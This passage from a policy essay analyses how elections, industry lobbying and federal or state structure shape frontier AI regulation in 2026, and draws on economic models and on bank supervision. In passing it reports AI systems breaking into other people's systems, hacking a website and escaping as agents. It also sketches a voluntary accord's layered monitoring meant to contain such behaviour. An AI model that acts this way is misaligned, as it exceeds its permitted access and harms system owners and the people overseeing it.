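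This argument depends on the yearly risk being low, and some people in the industry think it is much higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If that chance covered, say, ten years and the yearly risk were constant, the chance of it happening within a four-year term would be about 11%. A politician who believed this would have selfish reasons to act. Smaller accidents also happen well within a term, as they did in the summer of 2026. The electoral calendar is most harmful when no smaller accidents precede a catastrophe, because politicians then have nothing to react to.

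### Growth and the race with China

The benefits of a lightly regulated industry come sooner. AP reported that Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the American stock market, and that he has bristled at anything that might hinder it. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), in early December he still held that nobody could put a brake on the technology. But he has spoken in favour of "kill switches", which would let a company shut down a dangerous system, while warning that burdensome rules could make the country lose its lead, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* noted in September.

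Clayton has made this argument most carefully. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", in remarks carried by AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He added that a leading country could better handle the dangers, including those from its adversaries. He had earlier rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would keep going, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

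Clayton may be right. If a Chinese lead would make a catastrophe more likely, even a regulator with no interest in votes would have to weigh that against the benefit of slowing down. Opposition to a pause is therefore weak evidence of a political failure. Resistance to safeguards that would barely slow development would be better evidence, but Clayton has shown little of it. In the interview that MeriTalk covered, he told Lara Trump that a proper system for reporting incidents was a central priority.

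David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as AI czar, supported the idea of a slowdown but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", KUNR reported. His advice does not account for why companies might want a rule. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

Democrats also have reason to seek credit for growth. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened forums on AI with technology executives, researchers and others. The bipartisan roadmap that followed in May 2024 recommended at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the resulting report contained little about guardrails, and that several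 bipartisan bills on AI and data privacy never became law. They partly blame Schumer's decision to close the forums to the public and press. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Whichever account is right, it is easier to build a coalition for spending money on an industry than for restricting it.

### How far a president controls the regulator

The central authority in Besley and Coate's model is a legislature, but a real regulator usually belongs to the executive branch. A president can choose who runs it, tell it what to do, leave it short of money and staff, or undo what a predecessor did. Trump, for example, rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

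Trump has changed course within his own term too. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent move in the opposite direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

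The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from breaking into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. Outside auditors assess both, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Signatories have promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, iDNES.cz reported, and the board committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

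These controls could catch plain carelessness, which may have been part of the problem at OpenAI in July. They do much less about the externality, because a committee of the company's own directors makes the final decision, and those directors have no more reason than before to spend shareholders' money protecting strangers. Fear of future regulation might give them a reason, but only if they think that a president who praises self-policing would regulate.

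The Super Intelligence Force shows how much a president can decide alone. Trump announced it on his own social network and named its members, who include the Pentagon's technology chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer-protection and competition agency. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP. He is also keeping his job as head of the intelligence agencies, according to Exame's *Quem é o homem escolhido por Trump* (2026), so the country's chief AI official works on AI part-time. The Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to study the risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, and Trump can then accept or ignore its recommendations.

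The Force has so far acted more firmly than this design would suggest. By mid-October it had begun work and told the laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He told developers that they were responsible if their products hacked a website, and gave the visa incident as a reason for considering mandatory reporting. Baker Botts reported that the Force is also examining whether existing law could make companies liable for harm. One of its vice-chairs, the FTC's Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies and may compel executives to testify. He has also warned against letting companies use safety fears to win rules that keep out competitors.

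Within three weeks of the accord, an administration that had asked for voluntary promises was considering compulsory reports. It had not gone much further by early December, when its officials met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. Everything the Force has done also depends on Trump's continued approval. A statutory regulator would at least keep its legal duties if a president changed his mind, though he could still appoint someone unwilling to perform them.

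### Can incidents and voters change this?

The 2026 incidents got the attention of Congress. In a letter of 24 September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico cited the July break-ins as a reason for a dedicated Senate committee. He wrote that the danger was "no longer a theoretical concern", according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Hindustan Times reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties promoted new proposals that month, after years of little action, but that there was little sign a gridlocked Congress would pass any of them.

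Public opinion is harder to interpret because poll results depend on the question asked. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". That question measures unease, and people can feel uneasy without wanting any particular law or being willing to pay for one.

Politicians could reasonably conclude from polls about the November midterm elections that regulating AI would be popular and that neglecting it would lose them few votes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes an exit poll in which over half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a poll by Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. The two results are compatible because a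 voter can call several issues major factors and still rank the cost of living above AI. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

The election went badly for the industry's allies. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026), and from January will hold 56 seats and control the House. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres, Mills reports. Some politicians had anticipated this. A communications adviser who worked on several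 campaigns told the Newsweek event at which Buchanan spoke that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had grown more sceptical of data centres as election day approached, although he had not seen their private polling.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to the result. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and classed 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as "boosters", but this shows little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. The ratings put the average Republican and the average Democrat close together on safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres. Voters choosing between typical candidates of the two parties therefore had little opportunity to express a view on frontier safety.

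Opposition to data centres is different from concern about frontier models. People complained about electricity bills, water and the local environment, and they could see the building site. Elected officials already have reason to notice such local and immediate harms. The midterms show that voters can punish politicians over AI when the damage is local. They give much less reason to expect voters to do the same over a laboratory's containment procedures, and even less over an accident in another country.

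The new Senate majority has nevertheless found electoral reasons to take up AI safety. In November John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Democratic leader how they planned to regulate AI, and proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on it. He wrote that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety. An election deadline can therefore encourage action as well as delay, if politicians expect voters to reward them for passing a law rather than for its eventual results.

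When Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership, he promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days. His plan included compulsory independent evaluations and clearer liability for models that companies use only internally, IBTimes UK reported. He lost by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). Schumer's office had also promised comprehensive legislation, and Van Hollen himself expected no big disagreement over the first hundred days, so the result was hardly a vote against AI regulation.

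Passing a law will be harder than promising one, because Democrats' 56 seats leave them four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to get past a filibuster and 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. "We have the power of veto", Trump said after the leadership vote, but he added that both sides wanted to make deals (WPXI's *The Latest*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told WFTV's reporters that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. A narrow bill might therefore attract enough Republican votes, particularly if Trump wanted credit for it.

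Democrats have not settled who would write the bill. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers to Hickenlooper's select committee, and said it would complement the existing committees. Their chairs were cautious. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others made no sense. All three might sincerely doubt that a new committee would help, but each also stood to lose some influence over a closely watched issue. On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new committee.

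## Is industry lobbying more damaging with one regulator or with many?

In Besley and Coate's model of a legislature, bad decisions come from voters who want their own district to do well. Companies have no votes, but they can offer politicians campaign money, expertise and the promise of jobs. A single federal regulator seems to favour the industry, because a developer has to persuade one body instead of fifty state governments. But that regulator also hears from every company at once, and the companies may want different things.

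### Why a few companies can out-organise the public

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a containment rule would cost five frontier developers $100 million each and be worth $2 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $680 million and the developers would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each developer would spend a few million dollars to stop it, while hardly anyone would take the time to support it for $2. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites later work in Stigler's tradition that explains the public's weakness by the difficulty of becoming informed and getting organised.

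In Stigler's case, established companies want strict rules because these keep out new competitors. Companies can also use their lobbying advantages to get weak rules, or none. The industry's demands are harder to predict when its members disagree.

Economists model such disagreements as common agency, in which several lobbies compete to influence one policymaker. Each lobby says how much it would pay for each possible decision. The policymaker then chooses the decision with the best combination of payments and public benefit. The payments can be bribes, but in the United States they are more likely to be legal campaign spending.

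Suppose a testing rule is worth $100 million to the public, and the regulator values $1 of contributions as much as $5 of public benefit. Developers would have to offer the regulator more than $20 million to drop the rule. If Developer A would save $15 million without the rule and Developer B would save $10 million, neither saves enough to justify paying that alone, but they could profit by splitting the payment. The public would lose $100 million, and the companies would keep less than $5 million between them after paying.

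Now suppose the rule is worth only $50 million to the public, and that B already complies and would lose $10 million in sales if A no longer had to. If B did nothing, A could get rid of the rule for a little over $10 million, which is what the regulator thinks keeping it is worth. But B can save the rule by offering about $5 million, because the regulator adds this to its own $10 million. The public keeps the rule because the two companies' interests conflict, which is partly luck, since B would have paid just as much to defend a useless rule that hurt A.

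### When companies agree and when they don't

In *Fiscal Federalism and Lobbying*, Bordignon, Colombo and Galmarini (2008) study which government functions should be centralised when lobbies influence policy. They find that lobbying harms social welfare less under centralisation if regional lobbies have conflicting interests. If the lobbies' interests are aligned, it does less harm under decentralisation, provided that policy spillovers onto people without a lobby are not too strong.

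*Fiscal Federalism and Endogenous Lobbies' Formation* (Bordignon, Colombo and Galmarini, 2003), an earlier working paper by the same economists, gives an example of conflict. Two regions each have a resident firm, and the firms lobby for permission to sell in both markets. A regional government always gives its own firm a local monopoly, even where competition would be better for consumers, because it counts that firm's profits as local income and ignores the other firm's. A central government counts both firms' profits and is harder to sway. When both firms already sell everywhere and want more of the same public spending, separate governments do at least as well as a central one. This version of the model has no spillovers.

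A simplified example, which is not taken from their model, shows why the proviso about spillovers matters. Two states each have one developer, which lobbies only its home government. A strict testing rule in either state costs the home developer $12 million and costs the other developer, which also sells there, $4 million. Officials again value $1 of contributions as much as $5 of public benefit. If a state drops its rule, the public suffers harm worth *H* million dollars, and a share κ of that harm falls on the other state.

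A state acting alone compares the harm to its own residents with the $12 million its home developer would save, so it keeps the rule if *H*(1 − κ) is more than 60. A central government compares the total harm with the $32 million the two developers would together save across both states, so it keeps the rule if *H* is more than 80.

| Harm from dropping the rule in one state | Share falling on the other state | Separate states | Central government |
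|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 10% | Keep the rule | Drops the rule |
| $70 million | 50% | Drop the rule | Drops the rule |
| $100 million | 10% | Keep the rule | Keeps the rule |
| $100 million | 50% | Drop the rule | Keeps the rule |

In the top row, centralisation does damage because the two developers can pool their offers. In the bottom row, it protects the public because separate states would each ignore half of the harm and so would accept a smaller offer.

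Economists once expected that merging jurisdictions would usually reduce lobbying, because a larger jurisdiction contains more varied interests and each has less influence. James Madison made a similar argument for the American union in 1787. Redoano (2007), in *Does Centralization Affect the Number and Size of Lobbies?*, points out that lobbies are nevertheless very strong in Washington and have multiplied in Brussels. She adds that if a special interest captures the only regulator, the people it harms may have no other authority to appeal to.

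In her model, citizens with a low, medium or high taste for a public good decide whether to pay the fixed cost of forming a lobby. Lobbies form more readily when groups disagree strongly and when minorities are large. Centralisation can raise or lower the number of lobbies. It can also lead them to spend more and achieve less, because they offset each other's influence, though the opposite can happen too. Even the threat of a lobby can change policy, because voters anticipate it when they choose whom to elect. Spending on lobbying is therefore a poor measure of the damage it does.

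The fixed cost of lobbying matters for AI because a group that wants to influence a single regulator needs only one office. Developers would save money by no longer covering fifty state capitals, but a small safety charity might gain more, since it could never have covered all fifty.

In 2000, Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee modelled the capture of local and national governments. In their model, as Redoano describes it, a single lobby funds the campaigns of two competing parties. Campaign spending sways uninformed voters, so the parties have more reason to please the lobby where fewer voters know about the issue. Bardhan and Mookherjee found that neither level of government is always easier to capture, because the answer depends on conditions such as how well informed voters are and how closely contested elections are at each level. National politics gets more press coverage than state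 legislatures do, which favours centralisation. But in the 2026 midterms AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, so politicians at either level could expect to favour the industry without losing many votes.

### Do frontier developers want the same rules?

Developers share an interest in low compliance costs, limited liability and quick releases. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. According to the study, many companies that supported regulation in public were also much less supportive in private.

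AI companies have more to disagree about when a rule would affect some business models more than others. Restrictions on open-weight models would hurt companies that publish their models and help those that sell access to them. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, the French developer Mistral opposed such restrictions with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former senior French official. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that he lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

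Audits divide the companies less clearly. All six that signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026 accepted outside auditors. The companies disagree over how far the government should compel them, and political donations are some indication of their positions. Anthropic has given half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have donated to a rival group, Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules. However, Brockman gave his own money, and many OpenAI employees objected.

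The two sides also disagree about pre-emption. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Leading the Future and most of the industry wanted a federal framework instead of state rules. Meta launched its own political committee partly to fight state regulation. Groups that favour stricter safeguards are more inclined to let states keep their own laws.

Bordignon and colleagues assume that each lobby belongs to one region, which describes frontier AI companies better across countries than across US states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all based in California, so companies on both sides already lobby California's legislature. Moving the decision to Washington would add few new opposing lobbies. An international regulator would add more, because both Mistral and the American companies would lobby it.

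The spillovers are much clearer. If κ is 0.96, as it would be for the United States if harm were spread evenly by population, the government in the example would give way to its home developer's $12 million unless the total harm exceeded $1.5 billion. The developers' interests are mostly aligned on containment and testing, which favours decentralisation, but the spillovers are far too strong for that result to hold. The case for centralisation therefore rests on the harm that separate governments ignore, since rivalry between the companies will not do much to protect the public. For rules with mostly local effects, such as those on how schools use AI tutors, Bordignon and colleagues' proviso is much easier to meet, and aligned lobbying is a good reason to leave those rules to the states.

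### What the companies spend

Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees about 15 ways in which industry might influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and control of information in nine. One form of agenda-setting was to warn that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed attempts to use regulation against competitors. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

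The study interviewed nobody then working for a company developing general-purpose models, and its counts show what informed observers believed rather than how often each method worked. In early 2024 no interviewee thought companies were trying to change who does the regulating, but by November 2025 an affiliate of Leading the Future had announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state ones, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

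Lobbying disclosures show that the companies have expanded their lobbying quickly. Anthropic registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, $2.15 million. The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's estimate. It is higher than the sum of the filings because the companies use different accounting methods.

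| Federal lobbying | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

The half-year figures are from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

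The filings list the topics companies lobbied on but not the positions they took. OpenAI, for instance, lobbied on how the government should oversee AI safety, which could mean asking for more oversight or less. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that spending does not show that a company got what it wanted. In June 2026, during a half-year in which Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying, the government used export controls to halt the release of the company's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Companies may also spend more because they expect tougher rules, in which case heavy lobbying would be a sign of weakness.

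Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, takes a firmer view. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), she attributes the lack of strict, enforceable regulation to industry lobbying, but she also says the industry resoundingly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws. The White House had its own reasons for light regulation, including growth and the race with China, and might have chosen it without the lobbying.

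Written comments on proposed rules are easier to study because they are public. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than others can match. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned companies overloading officials with information. Neither study provides much evidence about what happens in private meetings.

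An agency may discuss a comment at length without changing anything in response. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

### What campaign money achieved in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races not yet called:

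| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive given whom it supported. In the general election it mostly backed candidates in safe seats, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED article relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Both networks concentrated on primaries. The Intercept's analysis of election filings, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026),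 found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, lost his congressional primary in June. Leading the Future had made him its first target, but Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so his loss is hard to attribute to money. His defeat may still have frightened other politicians, although it also provoked opponents of Leading the Future. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

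Politicians who accept an industry's help do not always support its policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Many people credit Fairshake, an earlier super PAC backed by the cryptocurrency industry, with winning friendlier laws, but Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that the evidence that it swung elections is weak.

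Money can still buy access to legislators, and access is more useful for stopping a federal bill than for passing one. A bill's supporters have to win in the House, the Senate and the White House, so its opponents can stop it by winning in any one of them. If creating a central regulator requires new legislation, an organised industry therefore has several chances to block it. Once the regulator exists, the same obstacles make it harder for the industry to get it abolished.

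### Did lobbying change any rules?

California's SB 1047 is the best-known test. It would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, though few of the companies wanted smaller models covered too. It is unclear from the public record whether his stated reason was his real one or a pretext.

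The changes to SB 1047 before it reached Newsom are better evidence of influence. Anthropic had asked legislators to limit the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and they did. They also dropped plans for a new state agency. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Granting Anthropic's request amounts to capture only if the change made the bill worse for the public, and it may also have improved the bill's chances of becoming law.

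New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required safety plans and incident reports, and prohibited the release of high-risk models. In December a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $118,350 opposing Bores, and reports soon followed that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. She signed the law that month after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul had been free to negotiate since June, so the timing is weak evidence that the advertisements changed her mind, but the amendments gave the bill's opponents much of what they wanted.

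Both states later adopted binding rules, in California's case through a narrower transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. So far, states have been more willing than the federal government to regulate an industry that lobbies both, despite the spillovers. The industry's preference for federal rules is consistent with this, although companies would also have a legitimate reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty.

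The EU offers an example of how companies lobby a more central authority. Wei and colleagues report that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with the industry. In 2025 the EU drew up a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had privileged access to the code's drafters. The final code still called for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, which suggests that access had not got the company everything it wanted.

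In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. The duties for general-purpose models took effect the following month anyway. But the EU's Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The companies therefore got part of what they had asked for. The Commission had also argued that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Companies that deploy AI had at least as much to gain from the delay as frontier developers did, so it is weak evidence of frontier developers' power in Brussels.

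### Regulating before the industry becomes too strong

The economist Steven Callander thinks the timing of regulation matters as much as the level of government. In *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), policymakers learn which rules they need mainly by watching people use the technology, and people use it more as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, so by the time policymakers know what to do, they may be too weak to do it.

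An industry's political power depends on how many votes its workers and suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and where its voters live. A rich company can therefore be politically weak. Callander also expects the earliest companies to lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Later entrants would then copy those methods to avoid a political fight, and better or safer approaches might go unexplored.

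He suggests giving authority early to an independent agency, preferably a new one dedicated to AI, because the US Senate's 60-vote threshold would then make it hard for a hostile majority to interfere. Another option is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies, for example by keeping the companies with the most money apart from those that employ many people and have the public's sympathy. If the industry were politically divided, companies might also have reason to reveal private knowledge about the technology when they lobby.

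One reply is that early rules may be bad. An agency that fixes its methods too soon could cause the same lock-in that Callander fears from companies. He accepts that nobody yet knows the best rules, so his proposal works better if the early law gives an agency its powers and leaves the detailed requirements until later.

Recent events also cast doubt on whether growth always brings political strength. The industry's spending rose sharply in 2026, but two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. This fits Callander's point that money is only one source of political strength, but the public might become more willing to support regulation as the industry grows. His case is stronger if voters lose interest after a quiet year while the lobbyists stay in Washington.

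However, a dedicated agency would deal mostly with frontier developers, and other industries would have less reason to watch it or argue with it. The common-agency examples suggest that a regulator with only one group of bidders is the easiest to influence when those bidders agree. The 60-vote threshold that would protect the agency could also prevent Congress from creating it.

### Could other professions capture the regulator?

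Dean Ball, a policy researcher, fears that a central regulator would become too strict. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) uses public choice economics, which studies the incentives of individual officials, lobbyists and politicians involved in regulation. Ball accepts that regulators often defer to the companies they regulate because those companies know more. But AI also threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and financial advisers, whose professional bodies are among the strongest lobbies in American politics.

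Each of these groups could ask a general-purpose AI regulator for protection. Doctors might want a rule requiring a licensed doctor to review any medical advice from an AI system, and lawyers might want the same for contracts. Each request could sound like a safety measure, but together they could slow the development of AI and keep cheaper services from people who need them. Ball calls such a regulator a "legal chokepoint" and would prefer competing private bodies to oversee developers under government supervision.

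Groups outside the AI industry do lobby on AI. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that more than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in the same period of 2023. Axios reported that the record industry's trade association spent $1.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, partly over the use of AI in creative work. This shows that threatened industries will lobby, but not that they would defeat the developers.

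Bordignon and colleagues find that lobbies with conflicting interests do less damage under a central government. Professions and AI developers want opposite things, so lobbying by professions might do less harm in Washington than in the states. American states already license doctors and lawyers, often through boards on which members of the profession sit. Lawyers who want to restrict AI legal advice have a better chance with a state board that hears mainly from local lawyers than with a federal agency that also hears from OpenAI and Google. Ball acknowledges that these pressures would arise under any system of regulation, but thinks they are especially acute when one body regulates a general-purpose technology.

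A narrower mandate would remove much of the opportunity. If the law let a regulator act only on dangers such as escaped agents and serious cyberattacks, lawyers could not ask it to decide who may draft a contract. Disputes over professional work would stay with elected legislatures, where Ball thinks they belong. Lawyers could still support long safety tests in the hope of delaying a competitor, so the mandate would also need time limits for testing.

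## What have central regulators done in other industries?

No government has regulated frontier AI long enough to show which of these models fits it best, but governments have tried parts of them in other industries. The best evidence comes from banking and water pollution, where economists can compare central and local officials who apply the same law. Mortgages, airliners and nuclear reactors offer less tidy evidence on how a central regulator uses its power.

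### Are central supervisors stricter than local ones?

Between 1996 and 2010, about 80% of American commercial banks had state charters. Each answered to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State and federal supervisors took turns examining most healthy banks of modest size, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule was fixed in advance, so a bank could not choose the examiner it expected to be more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks under the same rules.

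The ratings run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but 45% of the upgrades. They also made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which indicates at least moderate concern. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. The overall gap was modest in absolute terms because most examinations don't change the rating. After an initial federal examination, the average rating worsened by about 0.07 points, and the next state examination reversed about 0.05 points of that.

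Banks in a federal period held more capital and reported more bad loans, and their lending grew no more slowly, which suggests that federal strictness was not simply excessive caution. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. A bank was about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the last two patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures. They wrote in their 2013 abstract that inconsistent supervision harms the effectiveness of regulation, but in the abstract of the published article (2014) they wrote only that it may.

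Agarwal and colleagues also tested why state examiners were softer. The local economy had the largest influence. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between federal and state ratings widened by about half. Examiners with less training and experience were also softer. The study found no support for the "revolving door" explanation, in which officials go easy on banks that might later hire them. Examiners in the lenient states were less likely to move into finance. The 2012 draft had suggested that capture explained some of the differences between states, but the later version did not find this.

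The importance of unemployment fits the theory of policy externalities fairly well. A state that keeps a weak bank open saves local jobs and lending, while a national insurance fund bears much of the cost if the bank fails. Federal supervisors have less reason to favour jobs in any one state.

However, "federal" in these results means the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. After allowing for differences between banks and over time, the study found no significant difference between state examiners and two other federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). No rotation covered those agencies, so Agarwal and colleagues draw no conclusion about them. The OTS supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators largely blamed the collapse on late action,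 which they traced to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to OTS supervision in 2007, after the OCC and the Federal Reserve became more critical of its business. Regulatory arbitrage is therefore possible between two national agencies as well as between two states.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied the start of the rotation. Before it, federal examiners joined state examiners in every cycle; afterwards, they came every other time. The study compared the affected banks with similar national banks and savings institutions over the two years before and after the change. The affected banks' ratings improved, and they held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. This is evidence against replacing federal inspections with state ones, but not against adding state inspections to federal ones, which was the stricter arrangement before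 the rotation.

### What the European Central Bank gained and lost

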